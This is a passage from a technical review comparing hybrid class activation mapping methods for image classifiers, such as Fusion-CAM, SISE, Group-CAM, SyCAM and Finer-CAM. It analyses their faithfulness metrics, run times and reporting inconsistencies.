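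The insertion and deletion results fit this suspicion, since broad maps tend to do better at insertion than at deletion. Fusion-CAM has the best insertion area of the seven methods tested (67.12%) but only the fourth-best deletion area (19.26%), behind Group-CAM (17.86%), Grad-CAM (18.23%) and XGrad-CAM (18.30%).

Fusion-CAM's overall score on ImageNet is 0.24 points higher than Group-CAM's. That is about half of FD-CAM's lead over Ablation-CAM on VGG16, which was already too small to be strong evidence. Fusion-CAM also had the best overall score on the other five datasets, and this consistency is more persuasive than the ImageNet result alone. Its lead over the runner-up was between 0.25 and 1.10 points on four of them and 5.20 points on PlantVillage, a dataset of plant leaf images.

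Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM both had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM on ImageNet when used alone, but replacing Grad-CAM with either one made Fusion-CAM worse. Its average drop rose from 13.25% to 14.77% with Grad-CAM++ and 14.91% with XGrad-CAM. Dekdegue and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's simpler gradients are a more stable basis for the blend. The other two maps may also resemble Score-CAM's more closely and so add less to it.

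### Run times

Fusion-CAM takes about 150 times as long as Grad-CAM (own calculation). Nearly all of that time is spent computing the Score-CAM map, because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. The steps Fusion-CAM adds take 0.18 seconds.

The blend therefore takes almost no longer than Score-CAM alone. It takes more than eight times as long as Group-CAM, and its overall score is only 0.24 points higher.

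UnionCAM takes 1.6 seconds longer than Fusion-CAM, even though both mask the image the same small number of times. The extra time might come from calculating a separate threshold for each channel, or from the software. Hu and colleagues report only 1.16 seconds per image for UnionCAM, but they used a newer graphics card and VGG16, which has a quarter as many channels in its last layer.

### Weights that anticipate the test

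UnionCAM and Fusion-CAM give more weight to the map whose masked image gets the higher class score. Their weights therefore depend on nearly the same quantity that average drop measures.

UnionCAM's average drop is guaranteed to be no worse than Score-CAM's (own calculation). Its last step returns either the Score-CAM map or a sum that keeps the class score higher than the Score-CAM map does, so the masked score is at least as high as Score-CAM's on every image. This guarantee would hold even if random noise replaced the gradient map. If Fake-CAM replaced the gradient map, the average drop would probably fall a great deal.

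The guarantee depends on the choice and the test using the same maps and the same score. Across three networks and six datasets, Dekdegue and colleagues found a lower average drop for UnionCAM than for Score-CAM in 16 of 18 cases. In the other two it was slightly higher, such as 35.36% against 33.58% for VGG16 on the leaf collection PlantK. The choice and the test must differ in those two cases, perhaps in how the maps are rescaled.

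Insertion and deletion are less closely tied to the weights, and UnionCAM's advantage mostly disappears on these metrics. With the ResNet-50, UnionCAM had a lower (better) average drop than Score-CAM on all six datasets, but its overall score was also lower (worse) on four of them. We would expect this if much of the improvement were specific to average drop.

Fusion-CAM has no such guarantee, because it does not choose between finished candidates, but it does well in both kinds of test. Its overall scores are better evidence for it than its average drop. Its lead is clearest on average drop, but that metric agreed worst with the known regions in the experiments of Domeniconi and colleagues.

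Dick, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) describe a related method in *MetaCAM as an ensemble-based class activation mapping framework improves model explainability*. They rescale the maps from several methods, add them up and keep only the brightest k% of the pixels. For each image, class and network, they try a range of values for k and choose the one with the best ROAD score. They also use ROAD to compare MetaCAM with other methods, which shows how misleading it can be to tune a map with the same measure used to evaluate it.

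For the class "cat" in a picture of a cat and a dog, MetaCAM's best initial combination had a ROAD score of 0.295. Adding a map of random noise raised the score to 0.314. Adding Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class and highlighted the dog, raised it to 0.393. Dick and colleagues suggest that bad maps force the method to keep only the pixels on which the maps agree most. Consistent with this, the best threshold fell from 19% to 15% with noise and 10% with Eigen-CAM.

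This explanation may be right, but noise contains no information about the network. If noise improves the score, either the score can rise without better evidence or the search is picking up chance variation, and one picture isn't enough to tell which. The paper's abstract compares the 0.393 with scores between −0.101 and 0.172 for eleven individual methods, none of which had a tuned threshold in that comparison. Thresholds improved those methods too, although MetaCAM still scored higher.

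For practical use, Dick and colleagues also describe the safer procedure of fixing the threshold and the set of methods on separate validation images. This would not solve the problem for UnionCAM and Fusion-CAM, because their weights come from the image they explain. Testing them with measures that don't use the map to mask the image would help more.

### Class discriminability and the missing baseline

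Both papers claim that their maps separate classes, but neither measures this. Hu and colleagues show one picture of a bulldog and a tabby cat in which UnionCAM marks the right animal for each class. VGG16 gave the bulldog 47.08% and the cat 41%, so the example doesn't include an unlikely class, where Li and colleagues expect score changes to fail. Hu and colleagues warn that the fusion may work poorly on complex scenes and overlapping objects. Dekdegue and colleagues also judge class separation by eye, and much of their discussion praises how completely the maps cover an object.

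A pointing game might well have favoured these methods. Suppose the gradient map isolates the cat in Li and colleagues' photograph, while the Score-CAM map covers both animals. Masking the photograph with the gradient map leaves only the cat, and the network might then give "cat" 90%. Masking it with the Score-CAM map leaves both animals, and "cat" may stay near 0.68%. The weights would then be roughly 0.9 and 0.007, so the sum would consist almost entirely of the gradient map, which separates the classes (own calculation). Weights from masked images could therefore help with unlikely classes in particular, but only if one of the two maps already isolates the cat.

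Dekdegue and colleagues left FD-CAM out of their tests but criticize it for relying on heuristic choices tuned for performance instead of theoretical principles. The criticism is fair for FD-CAM's offset of 0.5, but Fusion-CAM's similarity rule has no derivation either. Fusion-CAM also uses a 10% threshold, chosen after trying values from 0 to 90% on the same datasets used for its main results.

The published figures don't show whether it is better to blend weights or finished maps. Hu and colleagues report an overall score of 45.3% for UnionCAM with VGG16 and 2,000 ImageNet images, and Li and colleagues report 45.33% for FD-CAM in a similar setting. Score-CAM has 43.6% in both papers, but the two tests may not be comparable because Grad-CAM has 40.2% in one and 42.4% in the other, a difference larger than either hybrid's lead over Score-CAM. Someone would need to run both hybrids on the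 same images to answer the question.

### One method, two results

Average drops are even harder to compare across papers. Hu et al. and Dekdegue et al. both tested UnionCAM and competing methods with VGG16 on 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They report the following average drops.

| Method | Hu and colleagues | Dekdegue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.30% | 16.88% |
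| Grad-CAM++ | 67.62% | 21.10% |
| Group-CAM | 63.46% | 16.23% |
| Score-CAM | 56.11% | 16.00% |
| UnionCAM | 43.15% | 15.03% |

A different sample of images cannot explain a gap this large. The ranking also changes, with Grad-CAM++ ahead of Grad-CAM in one column and behind it in the other. UnionCAM comes first in both, but its lead over Score-CAM shrinks from 13 points to one. Fusion-CAM improved on UnionCAM by 3.5 points in a shared test, whereas comparing Fusion-CAM's 11.49% on VGG16 with the 43.15% in UnionCAM's own paper would give an improvement of almost 32 points.

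Image preparation is one possible cause. Dekdegue and colleagues scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1, then subtracted the ImageNet mean and divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual input for this network. Hu and colleagues write that they only scaled the values to between 0 and 1. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229. A network designed for normalised input would therefore process values from 0 to 1 as if the original red values lay between 0.485 and 0.714 (own calculation), which corresponds to a pale picture with little contrast. Masking would weaken that picture further, and the class score might then collapse easily.

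The insertion scores are evidence against this explanation. Hu and colleagues report 53.5% for Grad-CAM, almost the same as the 0.536 in Li and colleagues' paper, so the network seems to have worked normally in that test. Hu and colleagues may have prepared the images differently for the two tests, or the way they rescaled the maps before masking may be the cause.

Sample sizes may also differ from what the text suggests. In Dekdegue and colleagues' results for MobileNet on ImageNet, the average increase of all seven methods is a whole percentage, such as 14.00% or 26.00%. With 2,000 images, it could be any multiple of 0.05%, so seven whole numbers would be extremely unlikely. With 100 images, every result would be a whole number (own calculation), and Fusion-CAM's two-point lead over UnionCAM in average increase on MobileNet would be a difference of two images. The main results with the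 ResNet-50 don't show this pattern.

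## Using gradients to decide what to perturb

Nearly all of Fusion-CAM's running time, and most of UnionCAM's, goes to Score-CAM's runs of the network, one per channel. Other hybrids save much of this time by first using gradients to select the channels or shape the masks, then running the network on only those masks. But they may discard a useful channel without measuring its effect.

### SISE

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (2021), proposed SISE, short for Semantic Input Sampling for Explanation. It has four phases:

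1. Run the network on the image and store the channels from the last layer of each convolutional block (a stretch of layers between two steps that shrink the grid).
2. Add up the gradients of the class score over all cells of each channel, and discard every channel whose sum is zero or negative. Upsample the others and rescale them to between 0 and 1, which turns them into masks.
3. Multiply the image by each mask, as Score-CAM does, and record the class score. Average the masks of each layer, weighted by these scores.
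4. Merge the resulting maps, from the first block to the last.

The choice of layers is based on the shortcuts in residual networks such as ResNet-50, which let a signal skip most layers but not those that shrink the grid. Sattarzadeh and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing one layer did serious damage only if it was a pooling layer. ResNet-50 has five blocks of this kind, with 3,904 channels in total at their ends.

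The filter in phase 2 keeps channel k if

α_k > μ · max_j α_j

where α_k is the channel's summed gradient and μ a threshold, normally 0. Apart from a constant factor, α_k is the Grad-CAM weight. After this step the size of the gradient no longer matters, so a channel that barely passes has the same standing as the one with the largest gradient.

In phase 3, SISE also divides each mask by the sum of its values. If a 1,000-pixel mask scores 0.9, each of its pixels receives 0.0009, while each pixel in a 100-pixel mask that scores 0.8 receives 0.008 (own calculation). This favours small objects and stops a mask from gaining weight by including background.

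The merging step adds the maps of two neighbouring blocks, then erases every pixel where the deeper map falls below a cut-off. Otsu's method sets the cut-off by splitting the values into a low and a high group that differ as much as possible. The final map can therefore include only pixels that pass the cut-off in the last block's map. If that map misses the cat's ear, the final map misses it too, even if all four earlier maps mark it (own calculation).

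### What the SISE tests show

Sattarzadeh and colleagues measured how much of each map's total value falls on the annotated objects in the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. They also measured the average drop, keeping only the brightest 15% of pixels so that broad maps had no advantage.

| Method | Value on the object, VGG16 | Average drop, VGG16 | Value on the object, ResNet-50 | Average drop, ResNet-50 |
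|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 55.44% | 49.47% | 60.08% | 35.80% |
| Score-CAM | 46.42% | 39.79% | 35.56% | 35.36% |
| SISE | 60.54% | 38.40% | 66.08% | 30.92% |

According to the extended version of the paper, the evaluation used a map for every labelled class in a picture. If a picture shows a cat and a dog, a "cat" map scores lower when it also marks the dog, so the share of saliency on the object partly measures class discriminability. In pictures with only one class, it measures localisation. The averages combine both kinds of picture.

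The VGG16 results match the claimed trade-off. Grad-CAM is nine points better at staying on the object, Score-CAM's drop is ten points lower, and SISE beats both on both measures. The ResNet-50 results support only half of the claim, because Grad-CAM and Score-CAM have almost the same drop. On COCO, a larger collection of photographs with more objects per picture, Grad-CAM has the lower drop with this network, at 33.42% against Score-CAM's 35.06%.

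Wang and colleagues had found the opposite order for the share of a map's value that falls on the object, with Score-CAM scoring much higher than Grad-CAM. But each of their images had only one annotated box. Score-CAM may locate a single object well but lose its advantage when other classes are present, which would fit the idea that it separates classes less well. The networks also differ, since those in the SISE tests were trained to recognise several classes in one image.

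SISE's success is hard to attribute to the gradient because SISE also differs from Score-CAM in using five layers, dividing by mask size and merging maps, and Sattarzadeh and colleagues didn't test a version without the filter. They did test stricter filters with ResNet-50.

| Threshold μ | Value on the object | Average drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.08% | 30.92% | 9.21 |
| 0.3 | 66.54% | 31.50% | 2.18 |
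| 0.5 | 65.84% | 33.31% | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 62.50% | 38.83% | 0.38 |

Raising the threshold to 0.3 makes SISE four times faster and worsens average drop by about half a point. Sattarzadeh and colleagues explain that channels with small gradients tend to get low scores anyway. That is plausible, but another explanation is that many channels highlight the same region, so removing some of them hardly changes the map.

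The default threshold removes half the channels, but SISE also uses additional layers, which largely offset the reduction. On ResNet-50, it scores about 1,950 masks, only 5% fewer than Score-CAM's 2,048 (own calculation). Yet SISE took 9.21 seconds and Score-CAM took 18.17, so most of that gap probably comes from the software. On VGG16, both took 5.90 seconds.

*Ada-SISE* (Sudhakar, Sattarzadeh et al., 2021) uses Otsu's method to choose a separate threshold for each layer and image. This table gives the average number of channels that remain after thresholding in each block of ResNet-50.

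| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| SISE | 31 | 130 | 262 | 515 | 1,008 |
| Ada-SISE | 26 | 114 | 179 | 420 | 551 |

Ada-SISE takes 6.29 seconds instead of 9.21, with the same average drop and a slightly higher share of value on the object. A fixed threshold of 0.3 is nearly as good and three times faster than Ada-SISE. Sudhakar and colleagues reject a hand-tuned threshold because it would depend on the training data and fail on new images. But in the extended SISE paper, largely the same group argues that the threshold's effect does not depend on the model or dataset. Neither paper tests this with threshold results from a second dataset.

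### Group-CAM

SISE uses gradients to choose masks, whereas Group-CAM uses them to build masks. Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *Group-CAM*, describe these steps:

1. Multiply every channel by its Grad-CAM weight.
2. Split the weighted channels into 32 groups, in the order in which the layer stores them. For VGG19, this means 16 channels per group.
3. Add up each group, apply ReLU, set the lowest 70% of the values to zero, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1 and upsample the result. This gives one mask per group.
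4. Use each mask to mix the image with a heavily blurred copy, so that hidden regions look blurred instead of black.
5. Run the network on each mixture and subtract the score of the fully blurred image.
6. Add up the masks, weighted by these differences, and apply ReLU.

Each image requires 34 forward passes (one for the channels, 32 for the masks and one for the blurred copy) and one backward pass. Score-CAM requires 514 forward passes on VGG19 and 2,050 on ResNet-50 (own calculation).

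The order of the channels in a layer has no meaning, but it can affect the map by determining which channels are grouped together. In the invented example with fur, snout and whiskers, suppose set A holds gradient weights. If all three channels share a group, the snout's negative weight cancels the dog and the mask shows only the cat. If the snout falls into another group, the first mask shows the dog at a quarter of the cat's brightness before the 70% threshold, and the ReLU removes the snout's contribution (own calculation). FD-CAM groups channels by similarity instead.

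Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness with VGG19 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ran the pointing game with a ResNet-50 on 5,000 COCO images.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Overall score | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 53.5 | 13.3 | 40.2 | 56.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.0 | 14.8 | 35.2 | 57.2% |
| Score-CAM | 55.1 | 11.5 | 43.6 | 51.0% |
| Group-CAM | 56.8 | 12.3 | 44.5 | 57.5% |

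Group-CAM keeps the pointing accuracy of the gradient methods and slightly exceeds Score-CAM's overall score, as one would want from a hybrid. It beats the best unblended method by only 0.9 points on the overall score and 0.3 on pointing. According to the text, Group-CAM has the best deletion score apart from XRAI, a method that tests segments of the image, but in the figures Score-CAM and RISE both do better and XRAI does worst, with 15.8.

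In the UnionCAM paper, Hu and colleagues report the same insertion score for Grad-CAM, and the same overall scores for Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, as the Group-CAM paper, although they describe a test with VGG16 and 2,000 images. If they took these baselines from the Group-CAM paper, UnionCAM's score of 45.3 comes from a different network and different images than the scores beside it. We then also couldn't use the insertion scores to infer how Hu and colleagues prepared their images.

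Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of groups, which nearly isolates the effect of the measured scores. With one group, the measurement only multiplies the whole map by a constant, so the result is a Grad-CAM map with its weak parts removed (own calculation). On 5,000 images, this version had an overall score of 50.51. The score rose to 53.07 with four groups, 54.17 with 32 and 54.56 with 256.

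Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few groups. The gain is entirely in insertion, which rose from 61.72 with one group to 65.48 with 32, while deletion worsened slightly, from 11.21 to 11.31. Broader maps could produce this pattern. Splitting the channels would also change the map even if every group got the same score, because ReLU and rescaling apply to each group separately. A test with equal scores would show how much the measurement contributes.

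The gradients may also matter less than the design suggests. When Zhang and colleagues use Group-CAM to create training images, they drop the gradient weights and the 70% threshold to save time. They write that this impairs the method only slightly, but give no figures for the comparison.

Five years later, the results look less favourable to Group-CAM. In the March 2026 tests by Dekdegue and colleagues, Group-CAM beat Grad-CAM on all six datasets in both overall score and average drop. But Score-CAM had a better overall score than Group-CAM on every dataset except ImageNet, which Zhang and colleagues had used for their faithfulness tests. Group-CAM and Score-CAM each had the lower average drop on three datasets.

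### Grad++ScoreCAM

*Grad++ScoreCAM* (Soomro, Niaz and Choi, 2024) proposes using Grad-CAM++ maps as the masks in Score-CAM, but its formulas and algorithm describe different calculations.

Soomro and colleagues call A^k a "gradient activation" instead of a channel and give no formula for how the gradient enters it. They define the final weight as C(w_k^c), where C is the score change for a masked image. But in Grad-CAM++, w_k^c is a single number, which cannot mask an image.

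The algorithm listing has other gaps:

- It calculates the score change for each channel, but the final sum uses a weight ω_k^c that the listing never defines.
- It uses the mask one step before it calculates it.
- It masks the image and records another class score after it has already produced the heat map, and does nothing with the result.

Soomro and colleagues also shrink the image to the size of the channels instead of enlarging the masks. For the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the network would then receive an image of 14 by 14 pixels. VGG16 halves the width and height five times, so the image would shrink to nothing before the last layer (own calculation). Their program must have done something else, at least for this network.

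Soomro and colleagues evaluate only faithfulness, reporting an average drop of 32.6% and an average increase of 31.4% on 1,000 ImageNet images. They call this vastly superior to existing methods. The original Score-CAM paper reported 31.5% and 30.6% for Score-CAM. The tests differ, but figures this close give little reason to expect a large improvement. The pictures with several objects each show objects of the same class, so they don't test whether the method separates classes. Soomro and colleagues promise faster explanations but give no run times.

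### Filtering compared with blending

When a method uses gradients to choose what to perturb, its measured scores can correct only overestimates of a channel's effect. A channel with a large gradient but little real effect may get a low score and fade from the map. But if a channel has a real effect and zero gradient, SISE removes it and Group-CAM multiplies it by zero before the first measurement. In the DeepLIFT example min(1, x + y), both methods would therefore miss the effects of x and y when x + y > 1 (own calculation).

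A blend may still recover regions that the gradient misses. Fusion-CAM can do so because it adds a complete Score-CAM map. FD-CAM also measures every channel, but its formula may then override the measurement.

How much this matters depends on the network and the layer. In ResNet-50, only averaging and one linear layer follow the last block, so the sign of a channel's gradient there always matches the sign of its contribution to the logit. SISE's default filter therefore makes no mistakes in that block when the gradients are taken from logits (own calculation). This isn't guaranteed in VGG16 or in the earlier blocks of any network. Eshghi and colleagues warn that gradients can become noisy in shallow layers, where SISE also relies on them. In all five blocks of ResNet-50, the filter keeps between 48% and 51% of the channels, as it would if the signs were random (own calculation). This is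 a reason to check the selection, though it doesn't mean the selection is random. Scoring the discarded channels for a few hundred images would show how many useful ones SISE loses.

The benefit is speed. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.09 seconds per image for Group-CAM and 2.46 for Score-CAM, while Dekdegue and colleagues measured about 0.5 and 4 seconds. The larger speed-up is a factor of 27, well below the factor of 60 expected from the number of passes on ResNet-50 (own calculation).

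Blending did better in the only shared faithfulness test covering several datasets. Fusion-CAM's lead over Group-CAM in overall score is tiny on ImageNet but between 2.0 and 10.1 points on the other five datasets (own calculation). Dekdegue and colleagues judged class separation only by eye, so it is unclear whether Group-CAM's better pointing accuracy over Score-CAM would offset this lead.

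## Searched weights and contrastive class scores as alternatives to a fixed blend

Researchers can search by computer for the weights that score best on a given test, instead of fixing a blend by hand as in FD-CAM. Another approach keeps the weighting method and changes the score it explains, for example from the logit of "cat" to the difference between the logits of "cat" and "dog". If subtracting cancels what the two classes share, score-change weights might separate classes without gradients.

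### Searching for a formula

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues search for whole formulas. Their program, SyCAM, starts from the channel weights of Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM (G, S and R for short). It also has versions of G that keep only the 5, 10, 20 or 50 highest weights and set the rest to zero, such as top5(G). A grammar, meaning a fixed set of rules for building expressions, lets the program add terms, multiply them, double one before adding it, or apply ReLU. The search goes from short formulas to long ones:

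1. Combine the existing formulas in every way the grammar allows.
2. Discard a new formula if it gets the same score as an earlier one on a sample of ten images.
3. Test the others on 100 images, then 1,000, then the full collection, and drop a formula as soon as it fails.
4. Accept a formula as the new best only if it has a higher average score and also wins on at least half of the images.

Three rounds produce about 1,000 formulas and a fourth would produce over a million, so the search stops after 6 or 24 hours. The grammar has no constants, exponentials or min-max normalisation, so it cannot express FD-CAM's formula.

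In the first experiment, SyCAM minimised average drop for a VGG16 on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. Grad-CAM had an average drop of 30.4% and Score-CAM 16.2%. The best formula, S + R, had 15.6%. It combines two kinds of score change and contains no gradients. Adding gradients to S improved the result by at most 0.03 points. But the gradient weights may be too small relative to S to make a difference, so a properly scaled blend could still do better.

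The next searches used 3,925 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They also used modified versions of deletion and insertion, which measure how far the class score moves over the first P steps, so higher is better for both. Each step changes one cell of the grid. These are the results for P = 30.

| Network | Test | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Best formula | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
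| ResNet-50 | Deletion | 0.6075 | 0.6017 | 0.6049 | G + top10(G) | 0.6079 |
| VGG16 | Deletion | 0.3344 | 0.3385 | 0.3523 | 4G + top5(G) + S + R | 0.3579 |
| VGG19 | Deletion | 0.3337 | 0.3340 | 0.3454 | R | 0.3454 |
| ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.5435 | 0.5349 | 0.5402 | G | 0.5435 |
| VGG16 | Insertion | 0.0957 | 0.1422 | 0.1160 | S | 0.1422 |
| VGG19 | Insertion | 0.0996 | 0.1422 | 0.1146 | 2G + ReLU(G) + S | 0.1424 |

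Two of the six winners mix gradients with score changes, as do four of the six for P = 10, but a mixture beat the best existing method by more than 0.002 only in the two deletion searches on VGG16 (own calculation). Even there, the results don't show what the gradients contributed, because S + R has no separate score in that test.

These results only weakly support combining gradient-based and perturbation-based weights. The search could mix the two kinds but often used only one, and which one depended on the network and the test. Gradient-based weights did better on ResNet-50, which has few layers after its last convolutional layer, while perturbation-based weights did better on the VGG networks. The reported scores also came from the same images used for the search, so some of the tiny gains may be due to chance.

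Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also searched for a separate formula for each of the ten classes on ResNet-50. This raised the average in three of four tests but lowered it in the fourth, deletion with P = 10, from 0.3619 to 0.3584. For churches, SyCAM returned a formula that scored 0.264, although Ablation-CAM, which the grammar can express as R alone, scored 0.280. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues explain that a method can score much higher on a small subset of images but lower on most images, in which case the acceptance rule excludes it.

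### Weights fitted to each image

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, blend finished maps and choose new weights for every image. If φ^1 to φ^k are the maps from k methods, the blend is

φ^ω = Σ_i ω_i φ^i, with ω_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i ω_i = 1

They choose the weights to minimise infidelity. To measure it, they replace a random fifth of the image with a blurred copy, record how far the class score falls, and compare this fall with the sum of the map's values over the same region:

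infidelity = E_I [ ( Σ_(p∈I) φ_p − (f(x) − f(x_I)) )² ]

where I is the blurred region, p a pixel in it, x_I the altered image, and E_I the average over many regions. Infidelity is a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver can find the best blend quickly. On VGG16, this takes about 0.8 seconds per image.

Decker and colleagues prove that a blended map's infidelity equals the weighted average of the individual maps' infidelities minus a term that grows as the maps disagree more. Suppose blurring a region lowers the score by 0.5, and two maps predict falls of 0.3 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16. An equal blend predicts 0.6, with a squared error of 0.01. If the maps instead predict 0.7 and 0.9, an equal blend has a squared error of 0.09, which is slightly below the maps' average of 0.10 but worse than the first map's 0.04 (own calculation).

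The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a blend beats the best single map in it. But the solver can give all the weight to one map, so the optimised blend is never worse than the best single map on the regions used for fitting. A second theorem limits how much worse the optimised blend can be overall than the best possible blend, and this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of regions.

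Decker and colleagues fitted the weights with 50 blurred regions per image and tested them on 200 new ones. On 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18, the fitted blend had an infidelity of 2.595, compared with 2.916 for the best single method and 2.928 for a plain average of all seven maps, so blending helped only when the weights were fitted. The weights also varied greatly between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which counts against using the same blend for every image.

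None of the seven methods in that test used measured score changes. A smaller test on 100 images directly compared methods that use them with methods that don't. The faithfulness correlation in the table is the correlation between the sum of a map's values over each altered region and the fall in the score.

| Maps in the blend | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three gradient methods | 2.82 | 0.46 |
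| Three perturbation methods | 2.92 | 0.44 |
| All six | 2.76 | 0.47 |

Combining gradient-based and perturbation-based maps helped a little, but some of the gain may come from using six maps instead of three. In another test with a ResNet-18 and 100 images, a different trio (DeepLIFT, VarGrad and Guided Backpropagation), all gradient-based, reached an infidelity of 2.46. If the two tests are comparable, the choice of methods matters more than whether the blend includes both kinds.

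### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional channels of the usual sort. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, and each head calculates how much information every patch of the image takes from every other patch. Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, multiply these attention values by their gradients:

M_h = ReLU( A_h ⊙ ∇A_h )

where A_h is the attention matrix of head h and ∇A_h its gradient. They weight each head by its share of the layer's total absolute gradient, then add up the layers, leaving out the early ones because these tend to be noisy. To decide where to start, they pick the layer that gives the best faithfulness score, such as insertion or deletion, on a validation set.

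FocusViT is a hybrid only in a loose sense. Attention is part of the network's normal calculation and doesn't measure a score change, so M_h resembles HiResCAM's product of channels and gradients. Measured score changes affect only the choice of the first layer, and the tested transformer has only 12 layers.

The formula may also contain a sign error. Ali and colleagues define the gradient using the loss, which normally falls when the class score rises. If the formula is taken literally, the ReLU would keep the attention that lowers the class score (own calculation). Their code probably reverses the sign or uses the logit instead of the loss.

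On five image collections, FocusViT had the highest faithfulness correlation of the six methods compared. It reached 0.035 on photographs of flowers, against 0.032 for the next-best method, and 0.156 on the Caltech-101 collection, against 0.015. All of these are low compared with the 0.311 that Decker and colleagues measured for plain Grad-CAM on another vision transformer, though the two tests may alter the images differently. Ali and colleagues report no results with all layers included, so it is unclear how much the choice of the first layer helps.

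They also conclude that FocusViT produces sparser maps, because it has the lowest sparseness on all five collections. But they describe sparseness as a measure of how concentrated a map is, so if higher values mean more concentration, FocusViT's maps are the most spread out.

### Optimising a flawed measure

A search for the best-scoring formula will also favor formulas that benefit from flaws in the metric. When Luque-Cerpa and colleagues allowed only gradient terms, the formula with the lowest average drop was ReLU(G), with 20.5%. Discarding negative weights tends to broaden a map, and broader maps score better on average drop. However, SyCAM's grammar can only produce weighted sums of channels, so it cannot produce Fake-CAM, the map that marks everything except one corner.

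Decker and colleagues' method has no such protection if the blend includes a bad map. One version maximises stability by minimising how much the blend changes when the image changes slightly. Fake-CAM never changes, so the solver would give it all the weight (own calculation). The default version reduces this risk by optimising infidelity and stability together.

Different measures of faithfulness can also favour different weights. In a test with seven gradient methods on a ResNet-18, Decker and colleagues used ROAD to measure how much the network's confidence fell without the most salient 10% of pixels. The blend optimised for infidelity, another measure of faithfulness, lowered it by 2.66, while Guided Backpropagation alone, one of the methods in the blend, lowered it by 3.09. The blend optimised only for stability did best, lowering it by 3.36.

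The problem is more serious when the target is a human annotation. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tuned formulas on 2,913 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients to make the maps match annotated areas of infection. The share of the map's value inside these areas rose from 15.7% with Grad-CAM to 16.1% with the formula 2G^5. The fifth power makes a weight twice as large count 32 times as much, so a few channels dominate the map (own calculation).

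In one X-ray, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted a spot outside the patient's body, while a tuned map concentrated on the infection. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues present the tuned map as more accurate. But if the network relied on something outside the body, such as a marking on the film, tuning would have hidden a problem that a doctor would need to know about.

### Explaining the difference between two classes

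Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, argue that the trouble with ordinary maps lies in what they explain. Similar bird species share many features, and a map for one species highlights all of them. They therefore replace the logit y^c with y^c − γ·y^d, where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the Grad-CAM weights become

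w_k^(c,d) = w_k^c − γ w_k^d

The table applies this to the earlier three-channel network, for "cat" compared with "dog" (own calculation).

| Channel | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Contrast, γ = 1 | Contrast, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Cat face | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

With γ = 1, fur disappears completely because it raises both logits equally. This full contrast also solves the logit-shift problem that Oh and Noh describe. Adding 3 to both fur weights changes the "cat" map but not the full contrast. With γ = 0.6, Finer-CAM's default, 40% of the shift remains (own calculation).

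The full contrast, y^c − y^d, equals ln(p_c / p_d), so it explains the odds of one class against the other. Its gradient doesn't vanish when the network is almost certain, unlike the gradient of the class probability (own calculation).

Subtracting one finished map from another is not the same as contrasting the class scores, because ReLU has already removed the negative values. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting the maps gave noisier results.

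### Results of Finer-CAM

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on five image collections of birds, cars, aircraft and fish. They trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and averaged the contrasts with three similar classes. Their main measure, the relative drop, is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability after they mask the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency. A higher value means that the masked pixels matter more to the target class than to the similar one.

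The table shows results for two bird collections. The last two columns give the share of the map's value inside the box around the bird.

| Method | Birds-525, relative drop | With contrast | CUB-200, relative drop | With contrast | CUB-200, value in box | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| Layer-CAM | 0.186 | 0.201 | 0.106 | 0.110 | 62.5% | 68.2% |
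| Score-CAM | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 67.0% | 68.3% |

The contrast improved every figure, but the gains in relative drop are modest and the measure is biased towards the method. On Birds-525, comparing Grad-CAM's target only with the second most probable class raised the relative drop to 0.198, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison optimises the measure directly. Comparing the target with the fourth most probable class gave 0.174, no better than plain Grad-CAM. The improvement in localisation is more independent evidence, since the boxes are not used to choose the weights.

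Ordinary deletion scores hardly changed. For Grad-CAM on Birds-525, the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.079 to 0.076, but another table in the paper lists 0.080 for what appears to be the same version. The small change is unsurprising, because deletion measures only the target class's score, and a map doesn't score better for leaving out evidence that a rival class shares.

### A separate score for each class

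Oh and Noh do the opposite with their second classification head, which scores each class independently. In training, each photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others. To stop the negatives from dominating, they weight the loss so that the one positive counts as much as all the negatives together.

The head learns some contrast because dog photographs serve as negative examples for "cat". But fur can still have a positive weight for both animals, so this score may not cancel shared evidence the way a difference between two logits does.

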